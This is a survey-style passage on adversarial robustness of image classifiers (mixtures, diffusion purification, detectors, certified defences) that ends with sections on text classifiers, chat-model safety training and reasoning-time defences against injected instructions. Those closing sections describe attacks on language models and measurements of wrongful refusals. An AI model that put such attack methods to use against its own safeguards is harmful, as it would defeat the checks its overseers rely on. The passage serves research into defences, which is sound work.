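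A trained mixing network is much less reliable. In one CIFAR-10 experiment, the robust network alone had 84.92% clean accuracy and 53.09% accuracy under AutoAttack. Bai and colleagues first trained the mixing network on PGD attacks that ignored it. The mixture then had 57.22% accuracy under the same kind of attack but only 40.04% under AutoAttack. Training on attacks like those in AutoAttack raised accuracy under AutoAttack to 42.78%, with 91.51% clean accuracy. Compared with the robust network alone, the mixture gained 6.6 points of clean accuracy and lost 10.3 points of robust accuracy. Adding an attack aimed at the mixing network lowered robust accuracy only slightly, to 42.66%.

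The trade-off was better with stronger networks. For CIFAR-100, Bai and colleagues combined a fragile ResNet-152, pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet, with a robust WideResNet-70-16. The mixture had 85.21% clean accuracy and 38.72% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. Compared with the robust network alone, it correctly classified 999 more of the 10,000 unaltered test images and 395 fewer of the attacked ones.

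### MixedNUTS

*MixedNUTS* (Bai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) removes the mixing network and widens the difference in margins directly. It first discards the fragile network's confidence, which doesn't indicate whether its answer is right, by giving the network's top class a probability of 1 and every other class 0.

They then transform the robust network's scores. The program rescales them to an average of 0 and a variance of 1, pushes those below a cutoff towards zero, and raises the results to a power, which is 4 for CIFAR-10. This increases the top score's lead much more when the decision is clear than when it is close. If the two highest scores are 2.0 and 0.5 after the cutoff, the fourth power increases the lead from 1.5 to 15.9. If they are 1.0 and 0.8, the lead grows only from 0.2 to 0.59, so the decision stays close.

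With these two changes, the mixture gives the robust network's answer unless that network assigns almost as much probability to the fragile network's answer. On CIFAR-100, w is 0.986, so "almost" means within about 0.014.

A search chooses the settings, so no training is needed. It tries 512 combinations and keeps only those that leave a sufficient margin on at least 98.5% of the pictures that the robust network classifies correctly under attack. Among these, it chooses the combination that leaves the fewest of the robust network's mistakes on unattacked pictures with a margin too large to override. After an attack on 1,000 pictures to measure the margins, the search takes under ten seconds on a laptop.

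Even with the best settings, the fragile network cannot correct about 67% of the robust network's errors on unaltered pictures in CIFAR-10, and about half in CIFAR-100, because the robust network's margins on those errors are too large. This limits what mixing can achieve with these robust networks, however accurate the fragile network is.

The table compares each mixture with the robust network inside it. Each pair of accuracies gives clean accuracy first and accuracy under AutoAttack second. The last column gives the number of arithmetic operations, in billions, needed to classify one picture.

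| Collection and mixture | Fragile network, clean | Robust network | Mixture | Work, robust network → mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, adaptive smoothing | 98.50% | 93.25 / 70.69 | 95.23 / 68.06 | 78 → 117 |
| CIFAR-10, MixedNUTS | 98.50% | 93.27 / 71.07 | 95.19 / 69.71 | 121 → 151 |
| CIFAR-100, adaptive smoothing | 91.38% | 75.22 / 42.67 | 85.21 / 38.72 | 78 → 117 |
| CIFAR-100, MixedNUTS | 91.38% | 75.22 / 42.67 | 83.08 / 41.80 | 78 → 108 |
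| ImageNet, MixedNUTS | 86.18% | 78.92 / 59.56 | 81.48 / 58.50 | 68 → 137 |

MixedNUTS recovers almost half of the clean accuracy gap between its two networks on CIFAR-100, and a little over a third on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. It loses 0.9 to 1.4 points of robust accuracy. Adaptive smoothing recovers more of the gap on CIFAR-100, about 62%, but loses 3.95 points.

MixedNUTS needs only 25% more computation than a large robust network on CIFAR-10. Someone who now runs just the fragile network would need about five times as much computation to switch to it on CIFAR-10, 3.6 times as much on CIFAR-100 and twice as much on ImageNet.

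Mixtures have the smallest gap to the best fragile model on all three ℓ∞ tracks in Bunzel's comparison. On CIFAR-10, the gap is 4.27 points for adaptive smoothing and 4.31 for MixedNUTS. The smallest gap on CIFAR-100 is 10.87 points, which matches adaptive smoothing, and the smallest on ImageNet is 9.52 points, which matches MixedNUTS.

The largest vision transformer from Wu's group, a single network, has since surpassed both mixtures in clean and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, it is 0.6 points behind MixedNUTS in clean accuracy but 2.3 points ahead in robust accuracy. The transformer could still serve as the robust partner in a mixture, though whether that would help depends on its margins.

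### Cleaning the picture first

Purification removes the attack from a picture before the fragile model processes it. Early versions rebuilt the picture with several kinds of image generator, but they were usually less robust than adversarial training. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) introduced DiffPure, which uses a diffusion model. Such a model learns to remove noise from pictures in many small steps, and can generate a new picture from noise alone.

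DiffPure starts from the picture it receives and goes only part of the way to noise:

noisy picture = √a · picture + √(1 − a) · random noise

The number a falls from 1 towards 0 as the amount of noise grows. The diffusion model then removes the noise step by step, and an ordinary classifier labels the result. The noise is supposed to mask the attacker's faint pattern while leaving the cat recognisable. Too little noise leaves the attack in place, but too much makes the diffusion model generate a different picture.

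Nie and colleagues prove that the distributions of clean and attacked pictures move closer together as the noise increases, but their theorem doesn't establish how close they are when the noising stops. Suppose a is 0.9 and pixel values run from −1 to 1, as is common for diffusion models. The noise then has a standard deviation of 0.32 per value, five times the largest change that an 8/255 budget allows. But the attacker's changes, unlike the noise, are coordinated across 3,072 values. Someone who knew the original picture and the attacker's pattern could still detect that pattern in the noisy version, where it would stand out by about ten standard deviations. This much noise therefore doesn't erase the attack completely, and purification depends on the diffusion model rebuilding the right picture.

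A second theorem shows that the distance between the purified picture and the original is at most the length of the attacker's change plus two terms that grow with the noise. For a CIFAR picture with a = 0.9, one of those terms is at least 26, while the attacker's change is at most 3.5 long. The theorem gives a reason to add little noise, but it can't show that purification brings the picture closer to the original.

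Purification produced impressive results in 2022. Nie and colleagues reported robust accuracy up to 5.44 points higher than that of adversarial training on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, and up to 7.68 points higher on ImageNet. Against kinds of attack not used in adversarial training, the advantage reached 36 points. This last result is the strongest argument for purification, because the diffusion model isn't trained against any particular attack.

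Purification also lowers clean accuracy, because the program has to purify every picture, attacked or not. On ImageNet, DiffPure has 74% clean and 43% robust accuracy, both lower than those of the adversarially trained Swin-L that MixedNUTS uses.

DiffPure's robust accuracies are also probably too high. The defense is hard to test, because an attacker has to account for a long chain of denoising steps and for noise that differs on every run. Earlier work on purification had often avoided computing gradients through the whole chain, but Nie and colleagues found a way to do it without running out of memory. *DiffAttack* (2023) nevertheless argues that existing attacks had failed on diffusion-based purification for technical reasons, including unusable gradients, memory limits and randomness. It reports successful attacks after addressing these problems.

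*Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) also re-examined the method and recommended settings for attack and defence. Later versions use the incoming picture to guide the denoising, or try to imitate the path a clean picture would take. According to *Random Sampling for Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification* (2024), these guided methods still lacked a basic evaluation of their own. RobustBench excludes defences that use randomness, so its leaderboards can't be used to check these methods independently. Some provable defences also use diffusion models, but the noise serves a different purpose there.

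### Refusing to answer

A detector passes ordinary-looking pictures to the fragile model and rejects suspicious ones. This is useful where a wrong answer does more harm than no answer, for example if a person can examine the rejected pictures. Detection seems easier than robust classification because the detector doesn't have to find the right class.

Protecting a fragile model with a detector that refuses suspicious inputs is in principle not much easier than making the model robust, according to a 2021 argument by Florian Tramèr. Suppose a system answers correctly on a clean picture, and on every version altered by at most ε it either gives the same answer or refuses. Given a version altered by at most ε/2, one could search everything within a further ε/2 of it for a picture that the system doesn't refuse. The search must succeed, because the original is in range and the system answers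 it. Any picture the search finds is within ε of the original, so the system's answer is correct. A detector that works at 8/255 would therefore give a robust classifier at 4/255 with no refusals. The search is far too slow to run, but the argument is a good reason to doubt any detector that seems to make robustness easy.

Detectors have also performed poorly in practice. Bai and colleagues based their mixing network on a detector that adds a branch to an existing classifier. In 2017, as they note, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner bypassed ten detection methods and cut this one's detection rate to nearly zero. Detectors tend to recognise the attacks they trained on and miss others, and Bai and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has found one that works universally.

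Refusals also make it easy to report flattering figures. Suppose a detector refuses 500 of 10,000 unaltered pictures, and the fragile network is right on 9,400 of the rest. Its accuracy is 98.9% on the pictures it answers but 94.0% on all of them. Only the second figure is comparable with the clean accuracy of a model that always answers. Under attack, the results might look like this:

| 10,000 attacked pictures (invented figures) | Right | Refused | Wrong |
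|---|---|---|---|
| Fragile network with a detector | 1,000 | 7,000 | 2,000 |
| Robust network | 6,800 | 0 | 3,200 |

The detector scores 80% if refusals count as successes and 10% if only right answers count, while the robust model scores 68% either way. Both counts are valid, but they suit different uses. Where refused pictures go to a human reviewer, for example, an attacker who can't cause errors may be content to send the reviewer 7,000 pictures.

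A fair comparison reports all three columns and lets the robust network refuse its least confident answers until it refuses as many unaltered pictures as the detector does. Robust networks tend to have small margins on their mistakes, so this could remove many of their errors too. The attacked test should also include the unaltered version of each picture, because an attacker may leave a picture unchanged, and a detector that refuses it has still failed to classify it.

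### Why defences that seemed free failed

These defences failed for similar reasons. Researchers often tested them with attacks designed for ordinary networks, which ignored the detector, the purifier or the rule for combining answers. Some defences hindered standard attacks by making gradients useless or by changing at random from run to run. A detector trained to recognise one attack will also score very well when tested on that same attack. In each case clean accuracy stayed high because the fragile model still made the predictions, and robust accuracy looked high because the test was weak.

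Robust networks with unusual designs can have the same problem. On CIFAR-10, SODEF, a 2021 defence combined with TRADES, had 93.73% clean accuracy and 71.28% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. Both figures were slightly higher than for the robust network in adaptive smoothing. An attack adapted to SODEF's design lowered its robust accuracy to 64.20%, more than six points below that network's.

AutoAttack had given a warning in that case. Square Attack, its gradient-free part, should rarely succeed where the other attacks have failed. If it lowers accuracy by another 0.2 points or more, the software reports that the result may be unreliable. MixedNUTS shows how a test can use this warning. On CIFAR-100, a first version of the attack gave 42.97% robust accuracy, and Square Attack found 12 vulnerable pictures that the other attacks had missed. After Bai and colleagues adapted the gradient-based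 attacks to the mixture, robust accuracy fell to 41.80% and Square Attack found no more vulnerable pictures.

A new claim of robustness without lost accuracy should come with at least the following evidence. Someone who knows every part of the system must attack all of it, using at least one method that doesn't need gradients. If the defence is random, the results should cover repeated runs. Robust accuracy should fall to nearly zero when the attacker is allowed much larger changes to each picture, because an attacker who can change a picture completely can always win. If a defence seems to survive this, it is preventing the test from working properly. The code and weights should be public so that other researchers can try to break the system, and clean accuracy should be measured with the defence switched on.

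Mixtures have an advantage over purifiers and detectors because they contain a network that is robust by itself. If that network's margin is large enough, no attack on the fragile network can change the answer. But the margin of an adversarially trained network remains uncertain, because researchers can only estimate it by attacking the network.

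## What does a provable guarantee cost in accuracy?

A model that withstands AutoAttack may still fail on a change that AutoAttack never tried, as happened with the MeanSparse networks. In *Lipschitz Thinking*, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out that adversarial training has the same weakness, because it lowers the loss only for the changes its own attack finds. A proof avoids this weakness because it covers every permitted change.

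For a linear classifier, proving that an answer is stable takes one division. The earlier classifier had 3,072 weights of size 0.01 and a total of +0.9 for "cat". An attacker who can change every input by up to ε can lower the total by at most 30.72ε, so the answer stays "cat" as long as ε is below 0.9/30.72, or about 7.5 colour levels. This proves that the answer is stable, but not that it is correct. If the picture really shows a dog, the classifier is wrong for every change within that limit, and the picture doesn't count towards certified accuracy.

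Guarantees are much harder to prove for deep networks. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, reported that no exact method had worked on networks with more than about 100,000 internal signals, far fewer than an ImageNet classifier needs. Researchers therefore restrict how they build classifiers so that a proof is easy, which lowers their accuracy.

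### Voting on noisy copies

Randomised smoothing turns any classifier f into a new one, g, that comes with a guarantee. To classify a picture x, g adds random noise to it many times, asks f to label each noisy copy, and returns the most common label:

g(x) = the class c for which the probability that f(x + noise) = c is largest

The noise on each input value comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Let p be the probability of the most common label, and suppose it is above one half. Cohen and colleagues proved that g then gives the same answer after any change with an ℓ2 length below

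R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a normal variable falls with probability p. If σ is 0.5 and f labels 90% of the noisy copies "cat", Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and the certified radius is about 0.64. With 99% of the copies it would be 1.16, and with 60% only 0.13.

The proof considers the base classifier f that would be easiest to attack among those that label 90% of the noisy copies "cat". All the inputs that this classifier labels differently lie beyond a flat boundary, and the attacker moves the picture straight towards it. Since 10% of the copies fall beyond the boundary, it must be 1.28 standard deviations, or 0.64, from the picture. More than half of the copies stay on the "cat" side until the attacker has moved the picture that far. For example, a change of length 0.5 leaves at least 61% of them there. The proof uses no other information about f,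 so f can be a network of any size or design.

More noise gives a larger radius for the same vote. When 90% of the copies vote for the winning class, the radius is 0.32 at σ = 0.25 and 1.28 at σ = 1. But noise also hides details that f uses. At σ = 0.5, the noise on a 224-by-224 picture has a typical length of 194, about 300 times the radius of 0.64 that a 90% vote gives. Cohen and colleagues trained their networks on noisy pictures, but clean accuracy on ImageNet still fell steeply as they added noise.

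| ℓ2 radius | Noise σ | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 67% | 49% |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 37% |
| 2.0 | 1.00 | 44% | 19% |
| 3.0 | 1.00 | 44% | 12% |

The third row corrects what looks like a misprint in the paper's summary, which gives σ = 0.50 and 57% clean accuracy for a radius of 2.0. At that noise level, the paper's procedure can't certify a radius above about 1.9. A later comparison in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) lists the clean accuracy as 44%, which matches σ = 1.

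That limit of 1.9 exists because nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network. Cohen and colleagues estimated it from 100,000 noisy copies of each picture and used a lower bound on p, chosen so that each certificate has at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same label, the bound stays slightly below 1 and the radius can't exceed about 3.8σ.

Each ImageNet certificate took 110 seconds on one graphics processor. Classifying a picture without certifying it took 0.15 seconds with 100 noisy copies, but 12% of the time the vote was too close to give an answer. With 10,000 copies, this fell to 1%. An attacker can also prevent an answer by moving the picture almost as far as the certified radius, which can make the vote nearly even. The certificate guarantees that an ideal vote over all possible noise would give the same answer within that radius, but a vote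 over a few copies may still give no answer.

### Reusing an accurate fragile classifier

Randomised smoothing works with any base classifier in principle, but a fragile one trained on clean pictures usually mislabels pictures with heavy noise. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) explains that this makes most pretrained classifiers impractical to use directly. *Denoised Smoothing* (2020) introduced a second network that removes the noise from each copy before the fragile classifier labels it. The theorem still applies because the denoiser and the classifier together count as one base classifier.

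The early denoisers were poor, and the resulting systems were less accurate than networks trained on noise. Carlini and colleagues replaced the denoiser with a pretrained diffusion model. They choose the point in the model's noising process that matches the noise used for smoothing. In the formula that DiffPure uses, where a falls as the noise grows, this means

σ² = (1 − a) / a

with σ measured on the diffusion model's own pixel scale. They then ask the model for its best estimate of the clean picture in a single step. DiffPure also adds noise and removes it, but it has no certificate, because it doesn't take the vote that the theorem requires.

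*DensePure* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2022) uses the same diffusion model and classifier but denoises each noisy copy in ten steps. Because the steps are random, it denoises each copy 40 times and takes a vote on the results. For each ℓ2 radius, the table gives clean accuracy on ImageNet, followed by certified accuracy. Clean accuracy changes along a row because larger radii need more noise.

| Method | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 | Radius 3.0 |
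|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denoised Smoothing | 60.0 / 33.0 | 38.0 / 14.0 | 38.0 / 6.0 | – |
| Carlini and colleagues | 82.8 / 71.1 | 77.1 / 54.3 | 77.1 / 38.1 | 60.0 / 13.1 |
| DensePure | 84.0 / 77.8 | 80.2 / 67.0 | 80.2 / 54.6 | 67.8 / 25.8 |

The fragile classifier in the last two rows is BEiT, a large vision transformer with a clean accuracy of 88.6% on its own. The classifier is the same with and without the defence, so the drop in clean accuracy comes from the guarantee. At a radius of 0.5, the drop is 5.8 points for Carlini and colleagues and 4.6 for DensePure. At a radius of 3.0, DensePure loses 20.8 points.

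Much of the improvement over the 67% from 2019 comes from the classifier, which is larger and was trained on more images. Xiao and colleagues also tried a smaller network trained only on ImageNet. Its clean accuracy was 81.5% alone, 81.0% inside DensePure, and only 73.0% with the single-step method. The half-point loss inside DensePure is probably too small to be reliable, because the BEiT version's accuracy is 80.0% in the same table but 84.0% in the main results.

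Xiao and colleagues ran the single-step method themselves and got 74.0% certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5, rather than the published 71.1%, which cuts DensePure's lead at that radius from 6.7 points to 3.8. Their experiments also help explain why they denoise in many steps while Carlini and colleagues use one. Carlini and colleagues found that classifiers do better after one step, because each extra step adds fresh noise and can only destroy information about the original. Xiao and colleagues saw the same when they labelled a single denoised result, but more steps improved certified accuracy when they took a vote over many results.

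DensePure's radii are 0.5 and 1.5 on the usual brightness scale from 0 to 1. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* gives them as 0.5/255 and 1.5/255, which makes the guarantees look 255 times weaker than they are. The post's accuracies are correct. It is also right that a change of this size can be invisible, at least if the attacker spreads it out, because a change of length 1.5 spread evenly over all the values of an ImageNet picture shifts each value by about one colour level.

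Accuracy falls further on CIFAR-10. Carlini and colleagues used a fragile vision transformer with 97.9% clean accuracy, which smoothing reduced to 88.1%. Fine-tuning the classifier raised this to 91.2%, with 65.5% certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5. Small images contain less detail, so noise obscures them more easily. Cohen and colleagues showed that a larger version of the same image remains recognisable under noise that makes the small one unrecognisable.

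Reaching this accuracy takes a lot of computation. On ImageNet, Carlini and colleagues use 10,000 noisy copies for each certificate and report that denoising and classifying one image takes 1.5 seconds, so a single certificate takes about four hours on one processor. On CIFAR-10 they process 825 images a second, so 100,000 copies take about two minutes. DensePure needs 400 denoising steps for each noisy copy, compared with one for the single-step method, which adds up to four million steps for 10,000 copies. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge how much computation DensePure needs and report that a lighter setting, with ten votes of two steps each, still gives useful certified accuracy.

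### Limiting how fast the scores can change

A different kind of network gives a certificate after running once. It relies on a known limit on the network's Lipschitz constant L, with changes to the input and to the scores both measured as ℓ2 lengths. If the constant is 1, moving a picture by 0.3 moves the list of scores by at most 0.3. The lead of the top class over the runner-up can then shrink by at most √2 times that amount, when one score falls and the other rises equally. The answer is therefore safe within a radius of

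(top score − second score) / (L · √2)

Suppose L is 1 and the scores are 2.0 for "cat" and 1.3 for "dog". The lead is 0.7 and the certified radius is about 0.49. This calculation is exact and uses no sampling, so the certificate can't be wrong by chance.

Nearly every standard network without attention layers has a finite Lipschitz constant, but its exact value is usually unknown. Multiplying the layers' constants gives an upper bound, but for an ordinary network this bound is too large to be useful. If each of 28 layers can double a difference, the bound is 2²⁸, or about 268 million, and the certified radius is practically zero. Designers therefore limit each layer's constant to at most 1. They also try to keep it close to 1, because 30 layers that each shrink differences by a tenth would leave only 4% of the difference between two pictures, and the network could hardly tell them apart.

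Orthogonal matrices avoid both problems because they rotate or reflect a vector without changing its length. Keeping a layer's weights orthogonal during training is difficult because an ordinary update makes them non-orthogonal. Brau and colleagues describe three solutions. The first adds a penalty for weights that aren't orthogonal, which brings them close but gives no strict guarantee. The second trains unrestricted numbers and converts them into an orthogonal matrix each time the network runs. The third changes the update so that it moves from one orthogonal matrix to another.

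In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) use this last approach in networks with up to two billion weights. They also had to replace convolutions, the small filters that most image networks slide across a picture. They proved that a filter on a single channel preserves all distances only if it has one non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1, so it can only shift the picture and perhaps reverse its sign. Their network instead shifts parts of its internal signals sideways and up or down, and mixes them with orthogonal matrices.

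The limit on each layer makes it harder to fit the training pictures. An ordinary network can greatly amplify a faint difference between two similar kinds of dog, but a network with a Lipschitz constant of 1 can't. In principle, a network can satisfy the limit and still be accurate when classes are well separated, because each distance in the nearest-class rule from Yang's group changes by no more than the picture does. But a practical network has to satisfy the limit in every layer and for every input, including inputs that look nothing like photographs. The limit also rules out the usual attention layers of transformers, whose Lipschitz constant is infinite. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certificates comparable to those of convolutional networks.

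Training also has to produce large leads, since a network with a constant of 1 and tiny leads has certificates close to zero. Loss functions for these networks reward a lead that is large enough for the chosen radius, which again trades clean accuracy for robustness. On CIFAR-10, an older network called AOL has 71.6% clean accuracy and 49.0% certified accuracy at a radius of 108/255, or 0.42. One of the LipNeXt networks has higher clean accuracy, at 85.0%, but lower certified accuracy at the same radius, at 43.3%.

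The table compares LipNeXt with BRONet at a much smaller ℓ2 radius, 36/255 (about 0.14). BRONet was the strongest earlier network of this kind in Hu and colleagues' comparison.

| Collection and network | Generated training pictures | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy, 36/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, BRONet (2025) | no | 81.6% | 70.6% |
| CIFAR-10, LipNeXt (2026) | no | 85.0% | 73.2% |
| CIFAR-10, BRONet (2025) | yes | 87.2% | 78.3% |
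| CIFAR-10, LipNeXt (2026) | yes | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| ImageNet, BRONet (2025) | yes | 52.3% | 40.7% |
| ImageNet, LipNeXt (2026) | no | 57.0% | 41.2% |

On CIFAR-10, LipNeXt's clean accuracy is only about two points below the 94.78% of the fragile WideResNet-28-10 on RobustBench. But LipNeXt has 512 million weights, about 14 times as many as the WideResNet, and its guarantee covers only very small changes. Generated pictures helped for the same reason as in adversarial training. Hu and colleagues found that, with the original pictures alone, enlarging the network further raised clean accuracy but lowered certified accuracy. They called this robust overfitting.

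On ImageNet the loss is large. LipNeXt's clean accuracy of 57.0% is 34 points below CoCa's, and when Hu and colleagues trained LipNeXt for a radius of 1.0, clean accuracy fell to 41.0% and certified accuracy to 22.4%. At the same radius, smoothing reached 57% clean and 37% certified accuracy in 2019, and DensePure reached 80.2% and 67.0%. LipNeXt still improves with size, though. On a subset of 400 ImageNet classes, making the network four times as wide raised clean accuracy from 40.5% to 51.7% and certified accuracy at a radius of 1.0 from 22.9% to 30.0%.

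### Guarantees against ℓ∞ changes

All these certificates use ℓ2 distance, whereas the budget for most robust models is set in ℓ∞ distance. An ℓ2 certificate needs a radius of at least 1.74 to cover an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, because moving all 3,072 values of a picture by 8/255 produces a change of that length. None of the methods that Carlini and colleagues compare certifies more than 40% of the pictures even at a radius of 1.0. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) gives a version of the margin theorem for general ℓp norms, but orthogonal layers preserve only ℓ2 length.

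Certified training usually handles ℓ∞ changes by bounding what each layer can produce. If each input value can change by up to eight levels, a value of 100 becomes the range 92 to 108. The program then computes the resulting ranges one layer at a time. If the lowest possible "cat" score is above the highest possible score for every other class, no allowed change can alter the answer. Training lowers a loss computed from these ranges.

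The ranges are usually too wide because the program doesn't track how the signals depend on one another. If two signals both equal the same input, their difference is always zero, but if each has a range of 92 to 108, the program calculates that their difference could be anywhere from −16 to 16. Training can narrow the ranges by shrinking weights, which reduces what the network can learn. Cohen and colleagues cite a related method for ℓ2 changes in which many weights became exactly zero. The five-layer network with provable guarantees on RobustBench's main CIFAR-10 track has a clean accuracy of only 44.73%, though its small size probably accounts for part of the loss.

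### Proved and tested accuracy at the same budget

Certified and tested accuracies are easy to compare wrongly. DensePure's certified accuracy of 77.8% on ImageNet and AdvXL's 71.0% under AutoAttack are for changes of very different sizes. DensePure's figure is for an ℓ2 radius of 0.5. AdvXL's is for ℓ∞ changes of 4/255, which can have an ℓ2 length of about 6.1 on a 224-by-224 picture, twelve times DensePure's radius and twice the largest radius in DensePure's results.

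CIFAR-10 allows a fair comparison, because RobustBench's ℓ2 track also uses a budget of 0.5.

| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 budget 0.5 | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer from Wu's group | 97.00% | 86.06% | AutoAttack |
| Carlini and colleagues, fine-tuned | 91.2% | 65.5% | proof, with sampling |
| DensePure | 87.6% | 64.6% | proof, with sampling |
| LipNeXt, with generated pictures | 92.7% | at most 55.8% | exact proof |

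LipNeXt's 55.8% is for the smaller radius of 0.42, so its certified accuracy at any larger radius is at most 55.8%. The adversarially trained transformer is 4.3 points ahead of the best certified system in clean accuracy and 20.6 points ahead in robust accuracy. The true gap in robust accuracy could be smaller, because the transformer's figure is an upper bound and the certified system's is a lower bound. Attacking the certified systems at the same budget would show how often an attack succeeds on the pictures they can't certify.

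## Does the same gap appear in language models and game-playing systems?

An image classifier chooses one answer from a fixed list, so its accuracy on ordinary pictures is easy to define. Language models and game-playing programs need other measures of ordinary performance. For chat models, researchers use scores on test questions in mathematics, coding and general knowledge, and the share of harmless requests the model wrongly refuses. The natural measure for an agent, a model that uses tools such as email or a web browser, is the share of tasks it completes. For a Go program, it is the win rate against a strong opponent that plays normally.

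Protection is harder to measure as well. Text has no agreed counterpart of the 8/255 budget, because changing a single word can change the right answer, and someone attacking a chat model can write whatever they like. Most tests therefore fix the kind of attack and the amount of computation behind it. They report the attack success rate, which leaves out inputs the system got wrong to begin with, so for a classifier

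robust accuracy = clean accuracy × (1 − attack success rate)

With 95% clean accuracy and an attack success rate of 10%, robust accuracy is 85.5%.

### Text classifiers

The closest parallel to the image experiments is in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* by Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024). They turned language models from the Pythia and Qwen2.5 families into classifiers for six tasks, such as recognising spam or deciding whether a film review is positive. The attacker can add a short string of text to the input but can't change the original text.

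Size alone did not reliably protect a classifier. On film reviews, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia classifier and less than 20% of the time against the largest. But on spam, a classifier with 6.7 billion weights was easier to fool than one with 124 million.

Adversarial training worked much better. In each round, Howe and colleagues attacked 200 more examples, added the altered versions to a pool, and trained the classifier on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and the unaltered data. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5%. Accuracy on unaltered inputs usually stayed the same or improved.

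This is very different from the image results, where adversarial training lowers accuracy by about 4 to 14 points for the same architecture. The threat model probably explains much of the difference. In one task, the classifier decides whether the first word of the input is longer than the second. The attacker can't change either word, so a program that compares them is perfectly accurate and robust. Nobody can write such a rule for photographs, where the attacker may change every pixel value at once. The robust classifiers also kept training on unaltered examples after the fragile versions had stopped, which could hide a small loss of accuracy.

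*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) uses data released by Howe and colleagues to measure how the resources needed for this protection grow with model size. Canale registered the method of analysis before looking at any results, which prevents a researcher from choosing a method to suit them. The study covers eight Pythia classifiers with 7.6 million to 2.6 billion weights. The target was an attack success rate of at most 10% that lasted until the next test, with clean accuracy within two points of its starting value.

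All 16 training runs on the spam task reached the target. The number of training examples they needed changed with the number of weights N as

examples ∝ N^−0.42

and the computation as

computation ∝ N^0.60

A classifier ten times larger therefore needs about 62% fewer examples but about four times as much computation in total, because each round takes more computation. The computation for pretraining, the initial training on general text, grows even faster. It is proportional to N, because all the Pythia models were pretrained on the same amount of text. The computation needed to reach the target fell from about 0.3% of pretraining computation for the smallest classifier to 0.03% for the largest.

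The exponents are uncertain despite the registration. The 95% interval for the computation exponent runs from 0.42 to 0.78. Howe and colleagues also varied the training recipe with size, from 60 rounds for the smallest classifiers to five for the largest, and strengthened the attacks more slowly for the small ones. Canale thinks this probably inflated the computation figures for small classifiers, which would make the exponent too low. The four smallest classifiers had the same recipe and give an exponent of 0.25, but its interval runs from −0.37 to 0.87. Both studies use the same training runs, so their agreement that larger models need fewer examples is not independent confirmation.

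The accuracy condition is also less strict than it seems. These classifiers get only 1% or 2% of unaltered messages wrong, so losing two percentage points of accuracy could double or triple their errors. All four tasks that Canale analysed are fairly easy, and the largest Pythia classifier is right at least 95% of the time on each. The gap is hard to see on easy image tasks too, as the tiny loss of accuracy from TRADES on MNIST showed.

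### Chat and reasoning models

A chat model that refuses every request cannot be misused, but it is also useless, so tests have to count how many harmless requests a model refuses as well as how many harmful ones it answers.

The loss depends heavily on the training method. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) compares two methods in which one model learns to attack while another learns to resist, testing both on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B. The original models scored best on most tests of knowledge and instruction-following. Self-RedTeam often lowered these scores noticeably and made the models, especially Llama, refuse more harmless requests. AdvGame, the paper's own method, kept the scores close to the original.

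*AdvChain* (2025) gives figures for two models that reason step by step before answering. In some of its training examples, the model hesitates over a harmless request and then corrects itself.

| Test | DeepSeek-R1-7B, before → after | Qwen3-4B, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 92.80 → 93.40 | 97.00 → 96.20 |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 51.30 → 49.33 | 71.35 → 69.50 |
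| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 37.60 → 36.50 | 53.03 → 52.40 |

Five of the six scores fell, and the average across all six dropped by one point. The largest drop, about two points on AIME, is less than one problem out of 30, so any single change could be due to chance, but the overall decline probably isn't.

Mathematics is also a weak test for lost performance. Adversarial training of an image classifier changes how it handles every picture, whereas safety training mostly changes how a model responds to requests that look harmful, and few mathematics problems do. Performance is more likely to suffer on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. On two sets of harmless requests chosen to test for this, the AdvChain models refused far fewer than models with conventional safety training. Both kinds of model had been hardened, so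 the comparison doesn't show whether AdvChain makes a model refuse more than it did originally.

The same limit applies to *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026). Its method, WARDEN, gives more weight to the attacked examples that a model handles worst. In one comparison, adding WARDEN to an existing form of adversarial training lowered the attack success rate from 3.125% to 1.25% and raised the average score on ordinary tests from 80.71% to 83.21%. Both versions had adversarial training, so the gain shows that one robust model can beat another on both measures, as with the best image methods. In some cases, WARDEN's extra protection came with more refusals of harmless requests.

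### More computation at answer time

In 2025, Zaremba and colleagues proposed making reasoning models reason for longer as a defence against attacks. The developer gives the model a rule, such as to ignore all text in a marked section, and the attacker may write anything in that section. With more reasoning, the model followed the rule more reliably, and the success rates of various text attacks fell towards zero. This looked like a way around the accuracy gap, because longer reasoning usually improves ordinary accuracy too and needs no adversarial training, although it requires extra computation on every request.

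The defence was much weaker for pictures. According to McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Get Rich or Die Scaling*, pictures altered to fool other models also fooled OpenAI's o1-v 46% of the time, and the largest amount of reasoning tested lowered this only to 39%. They think a model can enforce a rule only if it still interprets the altered input correctly. They hypothesize that extra computation helps more when the parts of an attacked input resemble the model's training data.

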